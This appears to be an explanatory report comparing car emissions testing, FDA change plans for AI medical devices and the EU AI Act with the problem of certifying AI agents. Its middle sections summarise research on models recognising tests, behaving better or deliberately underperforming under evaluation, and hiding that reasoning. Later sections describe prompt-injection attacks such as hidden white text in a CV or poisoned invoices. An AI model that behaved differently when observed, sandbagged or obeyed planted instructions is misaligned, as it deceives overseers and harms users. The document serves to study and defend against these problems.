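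Repeating the laboratory test every week would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), discovered the excess emissions by fitting three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. The ICCT had expected the US versions of the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

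DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the road tests with raising the questions that led regulators to the software. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015 because regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

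Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims. Repairing the cars took longer. EPA and California approved the first fix in January 2017, rejected one for manual Passats that September, and were still approving others in July 2018. A week after its first notice, EPA announced that it would screen for such software from then on, which meant testing cars in ways their makers could not predict.

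### What Europe changed

Europe had far more diesel cars. A national authority approved each type of car after a laboratory test, often run by a company the carmaker paid, and the approval was valid across the EU. In 2014 the ICCT compiled road measurements of 15 recent diesel cars and found that their NOx emissions averaged about seven times the newest EU limit. Carmakers defended much of the gap by citing a legal exception that let them cut back emission controls to protect the engine.

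The European Commission had started work on a road test in 2011, and the scandal gave the work political support. Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways, with portable equipment attached to measure emissions. The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. On the road, the rules let a car exceed the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor", partly because portable equipment is less accurate and partly, at first, to give carmakers time to adapt.

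| New types approved from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed in the road test |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the Commission had no power to loosen the limit in this way, but the Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

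Carmakers must now also test cars after approval, using cars that customers already own, up to five years old or 100,000 kilometres. Accredited independent laboratories can run the same tests. Since September 2020, each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year, so a country that registers a million must test at least 25. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car. The Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, adds on-board monitoring, in which sensors in each car track its emissions and record when they are too high. It set the start date as 29 November 2026 for new types of car and a year later for all new cars.

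Emissions on the road fell. Germany's environment agency reported in 2019 that Euro 5 diesels, the generation at the centre of the scandal, emitted well above their limit of 180 milligrams per kilometre. The first cars approved under the road test averaged less than their limit of 80. Better catalysts, fines and city bans on older diesels arrived in the same years, so the fall can't all be attributed to the road test. The test also covers only a certain range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and the Commission's researchers measured higher emissions when they drove outside that range.

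### Can AI models tell a test from real use?

A model can behave differently under test even if nobody programs it to. Its training data includes a lot of writing about how people test AI, and many tests don't look like ordinary work. To measure how well a model can distinguish tests from real use, researchers usually show it a transcript and ask which of the two it came from. A common score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

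Needham and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, and they scored between 0.76 and 0.89. At 0.89, a model gets about one pair in nine wrong. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

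Some of this ability is shallow. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that their detection of tests mostly tracked the benchmark's format, such as multiple choice. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of real transcripts affects the scores, because every model rated conversations with answers from Claude Opus 4.5 as more genuine. They treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

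It is harder to establish whether models suspect a test when nobody asks them, but one method is to read what they write. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as simulated research assistants at an AI company, gave them chances to sabotage safety research, and counted how often they mentioned being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) searched real traffic for reasoning about grading or oversight.

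Another method looks for suspicion that the model doesn't express. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of Claude turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

| Where the model was working | What the researchers counted | Share |
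|---|---|---|
| Sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Written mentions of a possible test | 36.3% |
| Sabotage scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 preview with reasoning | Written mentions of a possible test | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Internal signs of suspicion | 26% of problems |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | Internal signs of suspicion | 16% |
| Real use of Claude, by users who had agreed to share data | Internal signs of suspicion | under 1% |
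| Real ChatGPT traffic | Written reasoning about grading or oversight | about 0.03% of replies |

The rows use different units, and Anthropic warns that its descriptions sometimes contain invented details. But the gap between 26% on a benchmark and under 1% in real use is too large to dismiss, especially because the benchmark measures coding skill and has no obvious trap.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal this suspicion. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In every model, a simple measure of internal activity, taken at the layer where it worked best, separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely helped predict which answers would mention a test. They report that one outside evaluator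 declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator was right to decline, though this left the developer without an independent assessment.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's ability to recognize a test while keeping the test the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an Apollo Research speaker described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). When researchers suppressed internal features linked to suspicious or fake content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, behaving more like its predecessor. Some of these features also responded to fiction and machine-written text, so suppressing them may have changed more than the model's suspicion.

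Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) and taught models about testing. They trained three open models on about 106 million tokens of invented documents that described what AI tests tend to look like but contained no actual test questions. After training, one model, Nemotron, refused 30.7% of harmful requests on a benchmark for agents, up from 9.7%. In simulated office dilemmas, its rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. The models mostly remained safer even in answers that never mentioned a test.

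Some results don't fit the explanation. A second model, GLM, refused fewer of the harmful agent requests after the training. Its harmful actions in the office dilemmas fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but training on random web pages cut them to 8.0%, so knowledge of tests can't be the reason. On another benchmark, Nemotron's refusals rose by 8.5 points in the hypothetical version and barely moved in the realistic one, as one would expect from a model that behaves better only under test. Refusals by the third model, Qwen3, rose by 15 points in both versions, which looks more like general caution. The study shows that reading about tests can raise safety scores, but it did not measure what the same models do for real users.

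A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models about an evaluation made them distort information less and take fewer risky paths, but also made them slightly more likely to underperform deliberately. Because the effect varies, an examiner can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

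OpenAI's own results are also mixed. As its o3 model learned to solve hard problems, the share of alignment tests that the model identified in writing as alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on these tests. In one of the scenarios, the model misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start. Between that stage and release, misbehaviour in a test about falsifying logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its other reasons.

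### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Volkswagen's engineers built the software on purpose, so regulators could look for it and prosecutors could charge the company. An AI model may behave better under test without anyone having designed it to, and its developer may be as misled as the examiner. A ban like the US ban on "defeat devices", the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, would therefore miss most of the problem. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI published many of the findings above about their own models. But a developer whose model scores well has little commercial reason to check whether the score overstates how well the model behaves outside the test.

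The wider European gap between laboratory and road results may be a better comparison than Volkswagen's fraud. Carmakers designed their cars around a predictable test, and the gap grew across the industry, including at companies that no court had found to have cheated. AI developers who train and select models using well-known benchmarks could unintentionally produce the same kind of gap.

Cars of one type are also nearly identical, so tests of a Jetta and a Passat on California roads could cast doubt on hundreds of thousands of others, and one test per 40,000 vehicles can be useful. Thousands of shops, however, might rent the model behind the refund agent, each with its own prompt, tools and refund limit. Testing one shop's agent in use reveals something about the shared model, but it can't show whether another shop has connected its payment server properly.

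The gap between behaviour under test and behaviour in use is also harder to measure for agents. Anyone with the equipment could measure a car's NOx emissions in the laboratory and on the motorway and compare the two. No instrument can do the same for a refund agent's mistakes, so somebody has to look at the order, the complaint and the policy and decide whether the refund was a mistake.

But the limit on certificates applies in both cases. Singh proves that a finite assessment alone cannot limit behavior that begins after observation ends. OpenAI added a related caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

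### Tests that resemble ordinary work

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced a method that replays past conversations with a new model and lets it write the next reply. Since real users wrote the requests, they contain few signs of a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that OpenAI can check its forecasts by measuring the same misbehaviour after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

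The method is weaker for agents, because what an agent does next depends on files, accounts and the replies of other software. OpenAI uses another model to imitate these, and the imitation may look fake. Ordinary conversations also contain few attacks. If ten of the shop's 10,000 daily emails are poisoned, a replay of 1,000 random emails would include about one poisoned email, far too few to support a claim about attacks.

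Souly and colleagues tried to make the whole working environment realistic by recreating coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code. They then showed three Claude models pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked them to pick the simulated one. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. But the models could still pick out the scenarios with opportunities for sabotage, and Souly and colleagues accept that this may be unavoidable when a test concerns a situation that rarely or never arises in real use. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models, but concede that their test could not rule out that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught.

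The shop has an easier job, since a poisoned invoice is supposed to look like ordinary mail. Testers can send one from an ordinary address during a normal workday, without telling the model's developer or the staff who run the agent. This is closer to Europe's checks on cars already in use than to a laboratory test. Each check takes more work than a replay, though, because someone has to set up a plausible order, make sure that any money comes back, and keep the shop's fraud team from spending a day investigating a staged theft. The shop could run a few dozen such checks a month to see whether its much larger set of laboratory tests gives similar results.

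Live operation also provides evidence, but mostly about ordinary requests. Reading a model's internal activity could help show whether it treats tests and real work differently, but Anthropic says its method takes too much computation to run over every word of a long transcript. OpenAI warns that training a model to stop reasoning about tests might only teach it to hide the reasoning, and for now it uses the written reasoning to check whether other detection methods work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, recommends that governments keep models' reasoning readable, give independent evaluators standard access, and strengthen safeguards after release.

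All the realistic tests need realistic data, which belongs to somebody. A NOx sensor reveals little about a driver, but the shop's saved emails contain names, home addresses and sometimes a medical reason for returning a pair of shoes. Removing these details protects customers but can make the emails look artificial, so the model may again recognize the test and behave differently. Asking for consent is fairer, but customers who agree may differ from those who refuse. The shop could also keep the emails on its own computers, run the tests there and send outside examiners only the results, but the examiners would then have to trust the shop to report them honestly.

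## Medical software: approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face a milder version of the shop's problem. The software and the hospitals that use it keep changing, though attackers are rarely the main concern. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Under the 510(k) route, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

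FDA authorises a specific version of a device. If the company later wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again and wait. It can make smaller changes on its own if it documents them.

This arrangement suits a hip implant better than software that learns from data. A company that has collected thousands of new X-rays might be able to improve its software in a few weeks, but each retrained version could need another application. A rule that protects patients from bad changes can also leave them with an older, less accurate version. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt.

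### Approving the test before the change

FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in 2019. A company submits the plan with its device, and FDA reviews them together. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without applying again, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, compares this to software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

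FDA authorised the first plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers all types of device, not only AI. FDA published its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider determines in advance.

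A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company intends to make. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy or accepting images from another make of scanner. The company must also specify how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software will make the changes. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

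The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers where new data will come from, what triggers retraining, which results count as a pass, and how users will learn about the update. The company must keep its test data separate from its training data, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals. If a new version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

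The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It therefore addresses the build-up of small changes that Srivastava's rules miss. The protocol's tests also help, because FDA wants the company to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose a plan allowed each version's detection rate to be 1 percentage point lower than the previous version's. After ten updates, the rate could be 10 points lower than the original. Applying the same margin to the comparison with the original would limit the total loss to 1 point.

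FDA's guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

### Retraining an X-ray classifier

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the company to retrain the software on new images to catch more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more types of X-ray machine.

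FDA leaves the percentages blank. Suppose the original version catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan requires the new one to catch at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The company tests the retrained version on 400 new X-rays of misplaced tubes. If it flags 376, or 94%, the confidence interval runs from about 91% to 96%, and the company can release the update. If it flags 364, or 91%, the interval starts at about 88%, and the update fails even though the observed rate is above the target. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, since a version that flagged every image would catch every misplaced tube.

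The next table shows where FDA draws the line in this example and two others.

| Planned change | What the company does | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Catch more misplaced feeding tubes | Retrains on new X-rays and meets the target | No |
| Catch more misplaced feeding tubes | Also teaches the software to detect collapsed lungs, equally accurately | Yes |
| Analyse skin lesions on more phones and tablets | Adds two phones that meet the camera specification and pass the test | No |
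| Analyse skin lesions on more phones and tablets | Adds a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Recommend better ventilator settings for one group of patients | Retrains, but judges correct answers by a different standard from the one in the plan | Yes |

The collapsed-lung feature might help patients, and the company has evidence that it works, but the feature still goes back to FDA because nobody there has reviewed whether that evidence is the right kind. The ventilator case is stricter. The company makes a change that FDA agreed to, but it likely needs a new application just because it can't follow the agreed test. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, confirms that the current version keeps both rules.

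The plan has two weaknesses. First, the company runs the tests itself, and FDA doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate, even when the company next applies. Second, the company decides how many retrained versions to try. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that independently tests ten of them has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. A good protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

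### What clearance misses

A failed update leaves the old version in use, which is safe only if the old version still works as well as it did when FDA authorised it. Recalls provide some evidence of how often devices turn out to have faults. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. The recalls involved 60 devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation (testing on real patients or their data).

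The early recalls suggest that many of the faults were there from the start and that review before sale missed them. But the FDA authorised many of these devices recently, and a device on sale for only eight months can't have a recall in its third year, so the 43% probably overstates how early faults appear. The link with clinical validation doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, since devices without it may differ in other ways. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, which is hard when software gradually becomes less accurate.

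Studies of models in use can detect such declines. Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risk itself. A change plan that tested only the ranking would have passed all seven every year, while doctors who relied on the percentages would have wrongly treated more and more patients as being in danger.

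A sudden change in the patients can do more damage. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched it off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alarms. Even on patients from before the pandemic, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the model scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. The case shows that a model can perform much worse in a hospital than its developer reported, and that it can need switching off even when nobody has changed it. It doesn't show that FDA's review failed, because FDA had not cleared this model.

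### From drift to generative AI

In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and hospital systems as causes of drift. FDA acknowledged that companies evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measurements hospitals and companies use, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It was especially interested in methods already working at scale. The request proposed no new rules. Mirto and colleagues note that FDA's separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft in 2026.

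FDA next published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that generative devices are harder to examine because they accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to similar ones. FDA proposes assessing them in a way that resembles how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then have to perform well in more realistic clinical settings, and then be checked further in use. The requirements would rise with the harm a wrong answer could do and with how much the device does on its own.

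Several of the proposals would also suit the refund agent. FDA would test the final product as users get it, rather than the model alone. According to Innolitics, the suggested tests include prompt injection and long conversations that try to lead the device outside its purpose. Innolitics says a device that refuses too much would also fail. An agent would have to notice tool errors and wait for human approval before doing anything irreversible. FDA proposes no separate regime for agents, but asks whether they need extra oversight.

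The most contested idea is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company could periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of the model, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It also acknowledges that the exchange would save those companies money, but says little about the patients who would use the device while the evidence is still coming in. The exchange is reasonable for software that explains a skin rash, but much less so for software that adjusts insulin, because a fault could go unnoticed until a patient is in hospital.

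There are practical obstacles too. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz adds that current rules require new checks when a company changes a device's design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. Stronger duties after sale, Lenz writes, may need new legislation. FDA deliberately left the question of its legal powers open.

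FDA also asked what a company should do when another developer updates the model inside its device. Innolitics had proposed in 2024 that companies repeat a test every night to catch such updates. A nightly test would detect a large change within a day, but a change that affected only a few unusual patients could go undetected for months. FDA suggested that model developers could voluntarily and confidentially file information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Such a file could supply part of the missing chain of custody for hosted models, but FDA notes that developers have little incentive to disclose.

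FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice by the time the comment period closed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Final guidance on generative AI may be years away. FDA took more than five years to get from its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on change plans, and at the same pace the generative AI guidance would arrive in 2032.

FDA has already cleared at least one device of this kind, in December 2025. The software comes from UpDoc, a company that uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. The language model talks to the patient but does not devise the treatment. This makes the device much easier to approve once, because an examiner can check the protocol line by line.

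### Could the refund agent have a change plan?

The shop could write a plan for some of its own changes. The plan might allow a move to a newer snapshot of the same model if the agent pays none of 300 new poisoned invoices, completes as many legitimate refunds as before, and makes a different decision on no more than 2% of saved requests, with a person checking each difference. An examiner who had approved these tests would not need to see every update. However, if the developer changed the model without telling the shop, the shop would not know to run the tests.

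The harder problem is keeping the tests meaningful. An X-ray of a misplaced feeding tube will still show a misplaced tube in two years, but thieves learn new ways to deceive an agent. A set of poisoned invoices that was difficult when the examiner approved the plan may be easy a year later, so the agent could pass every update while becoming less safe against current attacks. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed that even an agent with no defences can get a perfect score against a fixed attack.

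The plan could instead fix the amount of testing effort. For example, two outside testers might get five days to write new attacks against each new version, and the shop would release it only if none of the attacks produced a payment above the limit. This would keep the test current, but the result would depend heavily on who the testers were, and a shop in a hurry could hire weak ones. FDA can compare a retrained classifier with the original because both face the same kind of X-ray, but no equally stable measure exists for how well an agent resists people who are trying to defeat it.

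Even this version of the plan would apply only when the shop changed something, so the shop would also need to test the unchanged agent regularly by attacking it.

Change plans could still keep some repairs from invalidating the certificate. The shop and the examiner could agree in advance on repairs that only reduce the agent's powers, such as lowering the refund limit, disconnecting a tool or sending all refunds to a person. The shop could then make these changes within minutes of discovering an attack. A new filter would need a quick test first, because it might block honest customers. The FDA already asks companies to consider when they would return a device to an earlier version, but an agent's earlier version may be the one that thieves have learned to fool.

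Approving changes in advance works best for an agent with a narrow job. FDA can tell that detecting collapsed lungs is outside the plan because the software's intended use is to find misplaced feeding tubes. The shop can draw a similar line around refunds. A general office agent that works in whatever apps its owner connects has no such line, and its owner may give it a new tool at any time, even long after the examination.

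## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment and monitoring after sale

The EU AI Act treats AI much as older EU laws treat lifts and toys. Before selling a system, its provider (usually the company that built it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the refund agent probably isn't one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the laws that cover them. Under the Act, the main requirement for a customer-service agent that issues refunds is to make clear that it is an AI, unless it also feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

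Hiring agents may count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines define the category broadly and include systems whose analysis of applications may restrict access to jobs.

Suppose the shop buys a second agent, which reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a human recruiter. The vendor, a software company, built it on a model rented from a large developer. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the shop is the "deployer". An applicant might attack the agent by adding a line to their CV, in white text on a white page, that tells it to rank that CV first. The high-risk rules will cover the agent from 2 December 2027. The EU delayed them by 16 months when it amended the Act in July 2026.

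### The vendor examines itself

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the agent. The provider first checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. This system is its written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining products. The provider also checks the technical documentation against the requirements for the agent, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database.

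The vendor still has reasons to be careful. National authorities can demand its documents for ten years, and the maximum fine for breaking the main rules is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act, unlike the EU's rules for cars, sets no minimum number of spot checks.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The agent must cope with errors and faults and resist outsiders who try to change its output. Where appropriate, the vendor must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. These attacks include inputs designed to make the model fail, and white text in a CV fits that description well.

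The Act sets no limit on how many such attacks may succeed. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the vendor chooses both. The vendor could pass the agent if fewer than 5% of a fixed set of poisoned CVs work on the first try. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had done well on fixed tests like this, but adaptive attacks then got past most of them.

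Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, are the exception in Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. Most of these don't exist yet, so for now a notified body, an outside examiner designated by a national authority, must assess the systems. Under Article 44, its certificate lasts at most four years, or five for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the body can renew it after a reassessment.

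The notified body carries out periodic audits between assessments, at intervals that the Act doesn't specify. The audits check that the provider maintains and follows its quality management system. The body may also test the AI system but doesn't have to, so an auditor could try no attacks and still confirm that the provider has a procedure for handling reports of them. The provider must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

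None of this applies to the hiring agent, which has no outside auditor and no certificate that could expire. The vendor must keep its declaration up to date, but the declaration has no end date.

### Four changes to one agent

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as either a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

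Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Replacing the model by hand doesn't fit that description, so a vendor that does this would have to argue that it had foreseen or planned the replacement, as the definition in Article 3(23) allows.

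The Act doesn't specify how precise a plan must be. The FDA reviews a medical company's change plan before the company can use it, but the hiring vendor approves its own. A court would probably want to see specific tests and limits, because the rule would have very little effect if a sentence such as "we may upgrade the model" covered every future model, as it arguably does. No court has ruled on an agent yet, so the table is based only on the wording of the Act.

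| Change to the hiring agent | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | The first assessment covered the upgrade and its tests, and the model passes them | Nobody planned the upgrade, and it makes the agent easier to fool |
| New tool | A calendar for booking interviews that the recruiter has approved | A web search that reads applicants' own websites |
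| Accumulated memory | Notes on how recruiters like their summaries laid out | Notes that lead the agent to favour graduates of one college |
| Edited prompt | A corrected spelling mistake | An instruction to mark down gaps in employment, or to suggest which staff to dismiss |

When the base model changes, the vendor can't tell whether the change affects compliance until it has tested the new version on old applications and new poisoned CVs. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who made the change, so an update by the model's developer could qualify without the vendor knowing about it.

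The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, may help. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The provider should use the agreement to demand notice of every model update, although a small software company may struggle to get that from a supplier with thousands of other customers.

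A new tool matters most when it gives the agent new material to read or more power to act. Web search would let an applicant hide instructions on a personal website as well as in a CV. A tool that automatically sent rejection letters would take the decision away from the recruiter, which affects whether the system meets the Act's requirement for human oversight.

Memory is the hardest case because no single date marks the change. The agent might save a note each time a recruiter prefers one candidate to another, and no single note would make much difference. If the documentation says that the agent learns from recruiters' feedback, the vendor has determined how the agent will change but not how it will behave afterwards. The exemption should cover such learning only within limits that the vendor has tested. For example, the vendor could rerun 1,000 old applications every month and reset the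 memory if more than 2% of shortlisting decisions differ from the original version's. Article 15 also requires the vendor to reduce the risk that biased output feeds back into later decisions. If white text hidden in a CV gets the agent to save a false rule, the vendor did not plan that change.

Who edits the prompt matters because, under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a recruiter at the shop adds the instruction about employment gaps, the shop might become responsible for the conformity assessment. In that case, the amended Act generally requires the original vendor to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give the shop access for testing.

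In all four cases, the provider repeats its own assessment after a substantial modification, and nobody outside the company has to approve the new version.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) treats the rule as a question about when an updated system is still the same one. He imagines software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists nothing important has changed. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

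Under Ferrario's proposed test, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the degree to which it meets them. The triage software would fail this test unless the provider had planned for the changes. The test is more precise than the Act, but it combines the commitments into one overall level, so a hiring agent that became more accurate but easier to fool could stay at the same level. Resistance to attack would need its own minimum, and checking that minimum would require attacking the agent repeatedly.

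The paper also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. This matters for agents with memory because, after a year, the shop's copy and a hospital's copy might rank the same applicant quite differently, so testing one would reveal less about the other.

Nannini and colleagues reach the strictest conclusion, that a high-risk agent with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently meet the Act's requirements. The word "untraceable" is important because a vendor can trace most changes if it uses a fixed snapshot, records every edit to the prompt and keeps dated copies of the memory, but it can't trace changes to the model behind an alias. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the systems and data it touches, and the people it affects. This is good advice because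 a vendor can't plan for changes to a tool it has forgotten the agent has.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Once the agent is on sale, Article 12 requires it to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people notice new risks and substantial modifications. The vendor and the shop must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an applicant plants a false rule in the agent's memory in February and the rule first affects a ranking in September, the record of how it got there may already have been deleted.

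Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the vendor actively collects and analyses data on the agent's performance to judge whether the agent still complies. Much of the data will come from customers such as the shop, which may be reluctant to share applicants' files. The vendor could include the results of attack tests, but the article doesn't require such tests.

Under Article 73, the vendor must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between the agent and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment,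 and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

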